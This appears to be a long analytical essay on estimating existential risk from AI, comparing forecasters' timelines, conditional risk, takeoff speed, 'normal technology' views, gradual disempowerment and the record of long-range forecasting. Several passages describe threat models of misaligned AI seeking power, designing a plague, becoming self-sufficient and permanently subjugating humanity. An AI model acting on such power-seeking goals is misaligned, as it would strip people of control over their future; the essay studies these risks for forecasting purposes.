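A hypothetical forecaster, A, gives dangerous AI a 70 percent chance of arriving within 20 years and a 95 percent chance within 100. A second forecaster, B, gives it 10 percent and 80 percent. Both think that dangerous AI, if it arrives, has a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophe whatever the year, so the total risk is a tenth of the chance of arrival. Over 20 years that risk is 7 percent for A and 1 percent for B, but over 100 years it is 9.5 percent for A and 8 percent for B.

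Over 20 years, A's estimate of the risk is seven times B's. Over a century the estimates are close, at 9.5 percent for A and 8 percent for B, because seven of B's eight percentage points come from arrivals between years 20 and 100. The remaining gap exists only because B gives a 20 percent chance that dangerous AI doesn't arrive within the century, while A gives 5 percent. Over a still longer horizon, the risk approaches a tenth of the chance that dangerous AI ever arrives, regardless of when it arrives.

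The near-date argument amounts to setting H at 20. Someone might have a reason for this, such as a belief that later harm counts for less, but it is a choice about which years to count and is not evidence about the AI. Even with H at 20, B's risk is 1 percent, which is ten thousand times Ord's estimate for asteroids and comets over a century.

Disagreement about conditional risk can matter more than disagreement about dates. Suppose LeCun persuades A that engineers will keep AI under control, and A lowers the conditional risk to 1 percent. A's 20-year risk falls to 0.7 percent, which is lower than B's, even though A still thinks dangerous AI is seven times as likely to arrive in those 20 years as B does.

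A later arrival probably lowers the conditional risk, because people can use the time to prepare. The calculations so far have left this out. Suppose the conditional risk is 15 percent if dangerous AI arrives within 20 years and 5 percent if it arrives later. A's century risk is then 70 percent of 15 percent plus 25 percent of 5 percent, or 11.75 percent. B's is 10 percent of 15 percent plus 70 percent of 5 percent, or 5 percent, which is less than half of A's.

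| Conditional risk | A, 20 years | B, 20 years | A, 100 years | B, 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% throughout | 7% | 1% | 9.5% | 8% |
| 15% for the first 20 years, then 5% | 10.5% | 1.5% | 11.75% | 5% |
| 15% throughout | 10.5% | 1.5% | 14.25% | 12% |
| 5% for the first 20 years, then 15% | 3.5% | 0.5% | 7.25% | 11% |

B's conditional risk of 5 percent depends on people using the extra time to do the work. If everyone shares B's timeline and is reassured enough to do nothing, the conditional risk may stay at 15 percent, as in the third row, and B's century risk would then be 12 percent.

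The conditional risk could also rise with time, for instance if computer hardware becomes so cheap that many careless groups can build dangerous AI. In the last row, B faces the greater danger over the century. With these two timelines, this happens whenever the conditional risk is more than a third higher after year 20 than before it. A long timeline therefore lowers the total risk only if it makes arrival within the horizon unlikely, or if people use the extra time well.

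### What waiting costs

The formula covers only the risk from AI, but other things could destroy humanity before superintelligence arrives. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses a simple model to examine whether superintelligence arriving later would raise or lower total existential risk.

The model relies on Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as an asteroid impact, builds up for as long as humanity remains vulnerable to it. A step risk comes with a single event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence, and waiting does not add to it. McAleese assumes that the total risk more or less stops growing once the first superintelligence exists, because either the catastrophe happens or the superintelligence is aligned, meaning it has the beneficial goals its makers intended, and protects humanity from all other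 risks.

To get a starting value, McAleese asked how likely a catastrophe would be if someone created superintelligence in 2022. Ord had put the risk from AI this century at 10 percent, but his estimate allowed for a serious effort to reduce the risk, and little of that work had been done. With no such work, McAleese thought the risk might be 90 percent or more. He settled on 50 percent and called it very uncertain. He then guessed that each year of alignment research would lower the risk by one percentage point, so the problem would take about 50 years to solve.

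McAleese took his estimates of the other risks from *The Precipice*. They put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and about 1 in 10,000 each for natural pandemics and all other natural risks. Together these state risks add only about 0.003 percentage points a year, roughly a three-hundredth of the amount by which a year of alignment research reduces the risk from AI. McAleese writes that if these were the only other dangers, humanity could delay superintelligence for a thousand years without accumulating much risk.

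Step risks from other new technologies are much larger. Ord gives 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and adding his figures for other human-made dangers gives a total of about 8 percent for the century. McAleese compares this with Ord's 10 percent for AI and concludes that the case for delay is less clear. If the other step risks are higher than the risk from AI, or are growing, it might be safer to build superintelligence sooner and have its help in reducing them. He still thinks another year of delay might well reduce the total risk, but that a delay of hundreds of years would be unwise.

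The case for delay is stronger on McAleese's own numbers than this suggests. Whether to wait another year depends on how much risk that year adds and removes. Spread evenly over a century, the 8 percent risk from other dangers adds less than a tenth of a percentage point a year, while alignment research removes a whole point. In the model, superintelligence in 2022 carries a 50 percent risk. By simple arithmetic, waiting 50 years brings the risk from AI close to zero and exposes humanity to a risk of between 4 and 5 percent from other dangers. The answer could change if the other dangers were clustered, because a delay through the decade in which anyone could first engineer a pandemic would add far more risk than a delay through an average decade.

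This result depends most on the assumption that risk falls by a steady one point a year, which a reviewer challenged. The reviewer would be very surprised if going from 50 to 49 percent took about as long as going from 2 to 1 percent, unless the number of researchers grew exponentially. McAleese replied that he had expected diminishing returns to be offset by more researchers and by research becoming more relevant as superintelligence drew nearer, but he conceded that he might have underestimated the diminishing returns. If each year of research instead removed 2 percent of the remaining risk, the first year would still lower the risk by one point, but after 50 years the risk from AI would be about 18 percent. McAleese also wrote that even if progress is uneven, its average rate will be linear, but that is true of any process over a fixed period and can't be used to predict what the next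 year of research will achieve.

The same reviewer questioned whether aligned superintelligence would reduce all other existential risk to zero. McAleese answered that the risk would become very low by definition, since such an AI would be safe and powerful enough to deal with the other risks. This isn't entirely convincing. Another commenter pointed out that governments whose interests differed from the AI's might go to war against it, which would be very risky if the AI was only moderately smarter than people. McAleese agreed that the period just before or after the AI's creation could be dangerous.

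His paper also gives reasons why the conditional risk might rise during a delay. A war between great powers could ruin the cooperation that safety requires. Computing power could also become so abundant that small groups with no safety staff could build superintelligence as soon as they know how (a "hardware overhang"). He doesn't quantify either effect, so the model's straight line leaves them out.

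A more recent and more mathematical treatment, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), considers an AI lab that is deciding whether to pause. Here the danger during the wait comes from the AI that the lab has already developed. A month's pause is worthwhile if

m × A > w

where A is the hazard still ahead if development goes on as planned, m is the fraction of it that a month of learning removes, and w is the hazard of standing still for a month. If the hazard ahead is 0.5, which corresponds to a 39 percent chance of catastrophe, and a month of learning removes 2 percent of it, the benefit is 0.01. The lab should then pause if standing still adds less than 0.01. A pause of d months lowers the total hazard by

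[(1 − e^(−m × d)) / m] × (m × A − w)

The first bracket is always positive, so changing the length of a harmful pause can't make it beneficial. The bracket also never exceeds 1/m, so with m at 2 percent, even an endless pause is worth no more than 50 times the benefit of the first instant's rate of learning. This is another form of the reviewer's point about diminishing returns. These results hold for a benchmark in which a pause changes when the lab reaches each milestone but not how it moves afterwards. The benchmark excludes a hardware overhang, so we can't use the formula to assess McAleese's worry about one.

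### Arguments with and without a date

Some arguments for concern include a date as one of their premises. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, is a careful example. His argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, that make plans, and that understand what having power over people would let them do. He gives each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. By 2070:

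1. It will be possible and affordable to build such systems (65 percent).
2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80 percent).
3. It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use (40 percent).
4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that cause enormous damage, say over a trillion dollars' worth (65 percent).
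5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40 percent).
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe (95 percent).

Multiplied together, these give about 5 percent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. He asks readers to treat all the numbers as tentative, and his central estimate had varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he was thinking about.

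Carlsmith chose 2070 to keep in mind that he and many of his readers, or their children, should live to see whether the claims are true. He says his main arguments don't need the systems to arrive in any particular period. If the first premise, that the systems will be feasible to build by 2070, is treated as certain, his original 5 percent becomes about 8 percent. Someone who gives that premise only 10 percent and keeps his probabilities for the others gets 0.8 percent. But this is only the risk by 2070, and if the systems are merely late, most of the missing risk falls after that date.

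The 8 percent also only approximates the conditional risk in the formula, because every premise has to come true by 2070. If the systems became feasible in 2069 and caused a catastrophe in 2080, the estimate would exclude it. Carlsmith notes that a later deadline, or assuming sufficiently advanced systems, would raise his numbers. A group of superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, put the risk from his six premises at 1 percent by 2070. In separate questions, they gave AGI a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2070 and, if it did, a 6 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Multiplying those gives 2.4 percent. Part of the gap between 1 and 2.4 percent probably comes from AI that arrives before 2070 and does its damage later, though the questions also describe slightly different events.

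Other reviewers of Carlsmith's report disagreed much more about the later premises than about the first. One gave the first premise 10 percent and estimated the overall risk at 2 percent. Another gave it 75 percent but put the overall risk at one in five million, because they thought it extremely unlikely that building safe systems would be much harder than building unsafe ones, or that humanity would permanently lose power.

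*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, makes an argument that does not depend on when powerful AI arrives. It starts from two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that it will destroy humanity if it does, and considers how either could be false. A scientific barrier might prevent such AI, or humanity might ban the research. If extremely powerful AI does appear, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any system that had that goal. Humanity is destroyed only if none of these four things happens. If each has a 50 percent chance of happening when the ones before it have not, the risk is 6.25 percent.

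Suppose there is at most an 80 percent chance that a barrier or a ban saves humanity. That leaves at least a 20 percent chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the overall risk below 5 percent, the chance of surviving such AI has to be at least 75 percent. Cappelen and his co-authors think this commits optimists to a strong claim. LeCun would probably make that claim without hesitation, so the calculation won't change his mind unless they also persuade him that alignment and oversight are hard.

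Their argument still has a time horizon, of a few thousand years, which makes a big difference to the first premise. They allow that language models may not lead to AGI, but consider that more relevant to the next few decades than to the next few millennia. A scientific barrier has to be close to permanent to save humanity in their sense, so a proof that AGI was 80 years away would barely affect their estimate. Their conclusion, a risk of at least 5 percent, also differs from Carlsmith's 5 percent by 2070 because they count a loss of human autonomy as well as extinction, over a period dozens of times as long.

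Cappelen and colleagues also disagree with McAleese about what happens after arrival. They expect each more powerful system to bring some danger, because no safety method is perfect and safety research will sometimes fall behind. Even a risk of 0.1 percent a year adds up to about 63 percent over a thousand years. If they are right, C depends on how many years remain between arrival and the horizon, as well as on how well people have prepared. An early arrival is then worse partly because it leaves more time for something to go wrong. The difference between arrival in 20 years and in 80 could matter a good deal if the horizon is a century away, but hardly matters if it is several thousand years away.

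### AI that nobody can yet describe

All these calculations need a conditional risk for AI that may not exist until 2070 or later. A sceptic can reasonably ask where that number comes from, since such AI may work on principles nobody has thought of. Seven of B's eight points depend on assuming that it will be exactly as dangerous as AI built in the next 20 years. A's 7 percent over 20 years has a better foundation, because it concerns AI that will more probably resemble systems people can already study. Carlsmith grants part of this when he says that timelines can affect how much evidence today's systems provide about future risks.

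The objection is even stronger if there is reason to expect late AI to be safer. One of Carlsmith's reviewers suspected that understanding an AI's goals and motivations is closely connected with understanding how to build such capable systems. If so, people who learned to build one would also learn much of what they needed to make it safe. A forecaster who shares this suspicion should lower the conditional risk for late arrival even if nobody does safety research in the meantime.

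The formula allows for this, since C can differ from year to year. A forecaster who is unsure about C for a given year should use the average of the possibilities. If the AI of 2070 is equally likely to carry a risk of 1 percent or 15 percent, the average is 8 percent. The average will be near zero only if the forecaster is confident that late AI will be safe. But late AI could be more dangerous than expected, for instance because safety methods developed on today's systems don't work on it.

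Some reasons for concern also don't depend on the design. Carlsmith describes his systems by what they can do, without assuming how they are built. He argues that power is useful for many goals, so a capable planner with the wrong goals would have a reason to seek it. He also expects competition to push developers into using systems they don't fully trust. Both arguments could apply to a machine built on unknown principles if it made plans and understood the world well enough. A machine that didn't would not count as an arrival of the AI he is worried about.

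However, general arguments of this kind can't support a precise figure. Suppose the conditional risk is 10 percent for arrivals in the first 20 years but can only be narrowed to between 1 and 20 percent for later ones. A's century risk is then between 7.25 and 12 percent, and B's is between 1.7 and 15 percent. B's longer timeline leaves B much less certain about the total, which could be well below A's or somewhat above it. For B's century risk to be under 2 percent, the conditional risk after year 20 would have to be below about 1.4 percent, and B would need a reason other than the later date to believe it is that low.

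## Which date matters: AGI, superintelligence or physical power

Anyone who estimates the risk from AI needs a date for when AI becomes dangerous, but that could happen at several points. AI might match human experts at computer work, then take over AI research, and later transform physical technology such as factories and weapons. People could also lose the power to reverse the harm AI causes before it reaches some of these points.

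Forecasts for these events are decades apart. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) gave mid-2028 as his median for an "automated coder", an AI that can take over an AI company's programming. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research and development by the end of 2028 at a little under 30 percent, up from about 15 percent. Ajeya Cotra of METR, which measures what AI systems can do, said in an interview published by the careers advice group 80,000 Hours in February 2026 that AI would probably outdo the best human experts at all remote computer work in the early 2030s. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI put his median for US economic growth above 5 percent a year at about 2055 to 2060.

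These forecasts are about different events, so they don't contradict each other. Someone could expect both AGI in 2030 and a fairly ordinary economy in 2050.

How far apart the events are depends on takeoff speed, which here means how fast AI goes from roughly human level to transforming the physical world. Bostrom defined it by the time from AGI to superintelligence. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, the researcher Tom Davidson measured the time between AI that can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. He guessed that training the more capable AI would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. He then simulated how quickly rising investment and AI's own help with research would provide that much. The median result was three years, which would require effective compute to grow more than twentyfold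 a year.

That result covers only what AI can do. Davidson's blog post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* distinguishes "capabilities takeoff" from "impact takeoff", the speed at which AI changes the world. The first could take three years and the second thirty if companies, builders and regulators move slowly. With so many meanings in use, Larsen understandably calls fast and slow takeoff very unclear concepts in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* and wishes people relied on them less.

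### Cotra's argument

In the mid-2010s, people arguing about AI risk often disagreed about whether AGI was 20 years or more than a century away. Many people who aren't worried about extinction now expect AGI within ten years, but Cotra thinks the dispute is still mostly about dates. In her view, many sceptics expect AGI very soon but don't expect AI to transform the physical world until much later.

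Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a panel on which the moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do. About seven of the ten panellists thought it would more likely than not arrive by 2030, but eight of the ten expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When Cotra questioned some of them later, they switched to a milder definition of AGI and said it more or less existed already. We can therefore infer little from a forecast of "AGI by 2030" about how much change the forecaster expects.

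To illustrate the disagreement, Cotra supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She then asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would make in each calendar year, and sketches three answers.

On the fast-takeoff view, AI improves itself through software alone and becomes vastly superhuman within months. Cotra and Piper's *Continuous doesn't mean slow* gives one reason to think this is possible: a company whose AI could fully replace its employees could multiply its workforce 100,000 times and put the copies to work on AI research. Physical technology barely improves during this period, then advances by centuries in months, weeks or even days. A misaligned AI could design a plague to kill everyone and use self-replicating machines to survive without people.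 A country with a six-month lead in AI could have weapons centuries ahead of its rivals'. Slowing down by even a year or two would be very valuable, because people could absorb one century's worth of technology before facing the next.

The slow-takeoff view also includes a feedback loop, but it requires AI to automate the physical work behind AI as well as improve software. That work includes mining, making chips and building the equipment for both. People would see signs of this before 2028, and even a slow takeoff would make the world unrecognisable over a few years, instead of months. The same dangerous technologies would still arrive, so extinction would remain possible, but people would have more opportunity to notice a problem and respond.

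On the third view, there is no takeoff. AI that automates science makes research modestly faster, or just keeps it from slowing down. No country gains an overwhelming lead, and no AI invents the means to survive without humanity. Slowing AI down would then delay better medicine and higher incomes but do little to prevent extinction.

These views help explain why people want opposite policies. Cotra says reasonable people who want to speed AI up tend to think that spreading its benefits will take 50 or 100 years by default, and would like it to take 35. People worried about extinction tend to expect the upheaval to take between a week and five years, and would like it to take ten. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, remarked that the two groups might even want a similar pace.

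Some people expect AI to add about 0.3 percentage points to annual economic growth, while others expect growth to peak at 1,000 percent a year or more. Cotra traces this disagreement to two readings of history. The slower camp points out that growth in the richest economies has stayed near 2 percent a year for 100 to 150 years, even as electricity, television, computers and the internet arrived. The faster camp looks back 10,000 years and sees growth accelerate from perhaps 0.1 percent a year in 3000 BC, as more people produced more ideas, which made it possible to feed still more people. If AI and robots can do everything needed to make more AI and robots, they could restart that loop. The slower camp's evidence is better documented, but it comes entirely from a period in which every new technology still needed human workers, which the faster camp expects to change.

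Whether slowing down would help also depends on how takeoff speed relates to the date of AGI. In Davidson's model, if AGI needs less computing power than he assumed, it arrives sooner and takeoff is faster. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a slow takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon, partly because the few companies now at the frontier could coordinate more easily. According to the post, a slow takeoff after a long wait would be even better, if people could choose it.

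### How far takeoff speed explains the dispute

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that people's worry is very strongly correlated with how much they expect AI to speed up science and industry. This is her impression from talking to people on both sides, and she says she is partial to the faster side. Different expectations about the speedup are a plausible explanation of why people disagree, but the correlation doesn't show that either group is right.

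Her description also combines the belief that AI will transform the physical world much later, say in 2090, with the belief that it never will. If it never does, most of the danger is removed rather than postponed. This second belief is about how powerful AI can become, so news that AGI will arrive next year wouldn't refute it. A fast takeoff doesn't necessarily lead to catastrophe either, and someone like LeCun would expect even very powerful AI to do as it is told.

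Physical transformation may also come too late to be the date to watch. Cotra expects that AI systems better than the best experts could use human labour to build their first robots and might, within a year or two, be running the factories that make their chips. People could lose control of AI at the start of that process, while the economy still looked normal. On the fast-takeoff view, people would see almost no warning in physical technology.

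The risk of extinction, however, depends a great deal on when AI becomes "self-sufficient", meaning that it has the mines, factories and robots it needs to carry on without human help. Until then, an AI that killed everyone would soon lose its electricity and spare parts. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra says self-sufficient AI is nearly imminent, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee says it might never happen. If Lee is right, an AI that wanted to survive would have a strong reason to keep people alive. But it might not have a reason to leave them in charge, and permanent subjugation would also be an existential catastrophe.

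### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case against takeoff in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades. New methods, the products that use them and the adoption of those products move at different speeds. After researchers develop a capability, someone has to turn it into a product, organisations have to change how they work, and everyone has to comply with regulations. A follow-up, *AGI is not a milestone*, argues that no capability threshold will bring sudden impacts. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent.

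Narayanan and Kapoor don't rule out catastrophe. Their essay covers accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment, and recommends resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan answers the question of how prepared people are for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track." He and Kapoor are more afraid of drastic measures against superintelligence, because they think those measures would make things much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology.

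The essay presents this as the median outcome and gives no probabilities. That is reasonable for a general picture of the future, but it limits what the essay can show about existential risk. A reader could accept slow change as the most likely outcome, still see a 10 percent chance of a fast takeoff, and have good reason to worry.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six theses that it attributes to Narayanan and Kapoor. These include the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people shouldn't prepare for risks that are "insufficiently immediate", which is close to the near-date argument. The second attribution seems a little unfair, because Narayanan and Kapoor favour building resilience, which is also a way of preparing. The paper's main objection is that AI will begin to improve itself within 2 to 10 years and will eventually be able to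 overcome the obstacles that the "normal technology" view relies on. If so, the speed at which human organisations adopted earlier technologies is a poor guide to how fast AI will spread. However, Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, accepts that AI systems are starting to build themselves but denies that automated research is enough to produce superintelligence.

In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor were more explicit about the limits of their argument. The journalist Derek Thompson had accepted their view of jobs but not their view of safety. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they reply that these were always separate arguments. Slow adoption limits the effect on jobs but not misuse, they argue, because an attacker can use a new capability without waiting for any organisation to adopt it. The risk of misuse depends on whether the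 capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society has prepared.

For misuse, the important date is when an AI first has the capability, which may be decades before it changes the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that when the internet was new, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They think AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders again, and that poorly defended schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk. They still oppose strict controls on which models companies may release. They say that models anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, so controls would delay attackers' access by a few months at most. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that time to find security flaws and to screen orders for synthetic biology, since a biological attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical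 skill.

This is a good answer to the danger of people misusing AI much like today's, but it is less reassuring about AI that can invent new weapons and act on its own. Their calm about such AI depends on there being no fast takeoff.

### Dangers that need no sudden event

AI may still cause a catastrophe if takeoff is slow or never happens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a scenario in which AI improves step by step and no AI plots against anyone, but humanity still permanently loses control of its future.

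Kulveit and colleagues begin by arguing that economies and governments serve people reasonably well now partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but more because these systems can't run without them. Labour has received about 60 percent of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Governments have needed taxpayers, soldiers and educated workers, which gave even some autocrats a reason to build schools and extend rights.

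Suppose AI becomes a better and cheaper substitute for people in almost every role. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to companies that don't. Most people no longer get their share of the economy through wages, so businesses have less reason to make what people want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less need of its citizens' support. Companies can use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for people to protect their economic position through politics. Culture changes too, because AI systems could keep spreading a belief that would once have died out with the communities it destroyed.

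In the milder version, people stay rich while their influence shrinks. In the worse version, AI outbids them for land, energy and raw materials until they can't afford to live. Aligning each AI with its maker's intentions would not be enough to prevent this, because the makers would face the same competition.

Kulveit and colleagues allow that voters could tax the new wealth and share it, but say this would take unprecedented redistribution. The main question is whether people who no longer have any economic leverage can keep the political power to insist on their share. Citizens of some oil-rich states have lived comfortably without much economic leverage or political power, but those states still need people to run them, so we can't infer from them what would happen if nobody was needed.

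Gradual disempowerment requires AI to reach a certain level of ability, but not in a particular year or at a particular speed. The argument would be just as strong if AI became a full substitute for people in 2090. Extra time could help societies write laws and learn how new technologies manipulate people, but it could also make them complacent. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise at first and collapse before automation is complete. Thompson took growing employment and wages in jobs that seemed vulnerable as a sign that AI is so far a normal technology. The model predicts similar gains early on, so we can't yet tell from those figures whether AI will remain a normal technology or wages will eventually collapse.

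Because there is no single event to wait for, the most important date is when people can no longer reverse the process. That could come long before anyone is poor, just as the easy time to deflect the asteroid Apophis would have ended years before an impact. The process could also begin before AI can do the jobs it threatens, since people who expect those jobs to be automated may stop training for them.

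In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts "decisive" risk, in which one overwhelming event ruins humanity, with "accumulative" risk, in which smaller harms, usually called ethical or social risks, build up until they pass a critical threshold. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the accumulative mechanism as a gradual weakening of society's resilience until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. For example, a country whose citizens no longer trust any news source might handle a large cyberattack far worse than it would have before.

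This mechanism depends even less on when AGI arrives, because the damage can begin with AI that already exists. It also undermines Mitchell's complaint that talk of extinction distracts from disinformation and bias. If Kasirzadeh is right, work on those problems also reduces existential risk.

It is harder to show that such harms would be permanent, as an existential catastrophe has to be. Societies have recovered from terrible wars and dictatorships. Kulveit and colleagues suggest this is partly because abusive systems have always depended on people and eventually collapse if they fail to meet basic human needs. Accumulating harm therefore looks most dangerous if AI has also taken over the work that made people necessary, which depends on how capable AI becomes.

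*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh's argument and that of Kulveit and colleagues both assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This seems a more serious problem for Kulveit and colleagues. People would keep much of their bargaining power if AI stopped improving while they were still better at a large share of jobs. Disinformation and the other present harms Kasirzadeh describes could still build up. But a temporary pause would not defeat either argument.

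### Concern without faith in language models

Byrnes worries about AI catastrophe but thinks large language models may level off before they become dangerous. He expects the danger to come from a later kind of AI. His doubts about language models are similar to LeCun's, but the two disagree about whether people could control the AI that comes next.

People can expect radical change without having much faith in current methods. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) calls himself "moderately bearish in the short term, and explosively bullish in the long term" in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He thinks that if AI were close to learning as people do, companies would not need to build in skills one by one through special training. His view is about progress rather than danger, but someone like Byrnes can accept it and remain just as worried about the long run.

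A stall in language models should still change the forecast. Suppose someone thinks language models have a 30 percent chance of becoming dangerous by 2040 and that, if they don't, some other method has a 60 percent chance of producing dangerous AI between 2040 and 2100. The chance of dangerous AI by 2100 is then 30 percent plus 60 percent of the remaining 70 percent, or 72 percent. If language models clearly level off, the chance by 2040 falls from 30 percent to roughly zero, but the chance by 2100 falls only from 72 percent to 60 percent.

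A stall could even make the eventual takeoff faster by creating a hardware overhang, meaning spare computing power that a much better algorithm could use at once. But many researchers are already looking for better algorithms, and most technologies improve through many small steps. If AI does too, a weak version of the new algorithm would probably appear first and give people some warning.

A sceptic can fairly object that this kind of concern is hard to refute, because whenever one method fails, people can worry about an unknown successor. The best reply is that human brains already do whatever language models turn out to be unable to do, so some physical mechanism for it exists. That is a good reason to think a machine could do it too, but we can't infer from it when to expect such a machine or how dangerous it would be.

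## What can be known about AI decades ahead

The first premise of the near-date argument is that nobody can say anything reliable about AI decades ahead. There is good evidence that forecasts get less accurate the further ahead they are made, and people have a long record of wrongly predicting human-level AI. But unreliable forecasts are not enough to support the argument, because a risk that nobody can estimate may still be large.

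### How accuracy falls with distance

Pessimists about long-range forecasting usually cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected probability forecasts from political experts in the 1980s and 1990s and checked them against events. In a 2015 book with Dan Gardner, he saw no evidence that anyone could predict politics or economics ten years ahead, beyond "the excruciatingly obvious" and some lucky hits. He wrote that in his own data, experts' accuracy declined toward chance five years ahead. On that evidence, even a 20-year limit on forecasting seems too long.

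In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) found that forecasting accuracy declined less over longer horizons than he had assumed. By the conversion in his notes, the forecasts of Tetlock's experts accounted for about 16 percent of the variation in outcomes one or two years ahead, and about 13 percent when they looked mostly three to five years ahead. Their accuracy was close to chance even at one or two years, and it moved closer at the longer range.

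Muehlhauser concluded that the historical record provides very little evidence about whether forecasts of ten years or more tend to be accurate. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and it is unclear whether a chess program counts. Others are precise enough, such as a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. But forecasters rarely said how confident they were, so someone who was right half the time could have been well calibrated or very overconfident. There is also usually no simple baseline to compare the forecasts with, so it is hard to tell whether accurate ones reflect skill or easy questions.

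He commissioned a study of several hundred long-range forecasts and had trouble learning from that too. Its researchers treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen, so they marked a 1975 forecast of the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985 as wrong by 13 years, because the antennas were already there in 1972.

As of 2019, nobody had shown whether people could forecast decades ahead. This is equally a problem for anyone who offers a confident date for AGI and for sceptics who cite the failure of long-range forecasting as an established fact.

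Better evidence came when the deadlines for Tetlock's oldest questions passed. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. Both groups had estimated the probability that particular countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group had also judged whether particular borders would change.

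The researchers used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0. Lower is better. A 90 percent forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while always answering 50 percent earns 0.25. For comparison, the researchers scored a rule that gave every country the same probability of change, equal to the percentage of cases in which change later occurred. This rule had an unfair advantage, since nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known those percentages.

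| Question | Years ahead | Forecasters' average score | Score of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 5 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| New nuclear powers | 10 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| New nuclear powers | 25 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Border changes | 5 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Border changes | 10 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Border changes | 25 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The forecasters' error more than doubled between 5 and 25 years, as the sceptics would expect. But even at 25 years the forecasters beat the rule on both subjects. Specialists in nuclear proliferation did best. On average, they gave a 72 percent chance of going nuclear to countries that did so within 25 years, and 9 percent to those that didn't. Specialists in border disputes did no better than other forecasters.

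Tetlock and colleagues are cautious about this result. They had chosen slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance, the samples were tiny, and people spent about a minute on each country. They attribute the success to easy questions in a calm period of history. The result refutes the idea that forecasting always fails beyond a decade or two, but it doesn't show that anyone can predict when AGI will arrive, which has never happened before and may depend on an unpredictable discovery.

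Another question in the same study is closer to the case of AI. In 1997 the forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years. The proliferation specialists put it at 11 percent on average and the others at 18 percent. Nobody used one, so the specialists got the better score. If someone had, they would have scored worse than the others. As Tetlock and colleagues point out, whoever gives a disaster the lowest odds necessarily scores best until it happens. People who have correctly said every year that AGI won't arrive soon have the same kind of record, which is some evidence of good judgment but much weaker evidence than it appears to be.

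### Sixty years of "about 20 years away"

Forecasts of AI have a bad record. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, gathered 95 predictions, dating back to 1950, of when AI would arrive. The predictions differed considerably, and most commonly put AI 15 to 25 years after they were made. A date like that is close enough to interest people and far enough away that nobody will check it soon. It seems unlikely that so many people arrived at it independently by weighing evidence.

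Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, and sceptics have often repeated the claim. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the mistake to how they had built and read a spreadsheet, and they agreed with her. Their paper therefore isn't evidence that AI researchers know no more than anyone else about when AI will arrive, though the predictions that had already failed were still wrong.

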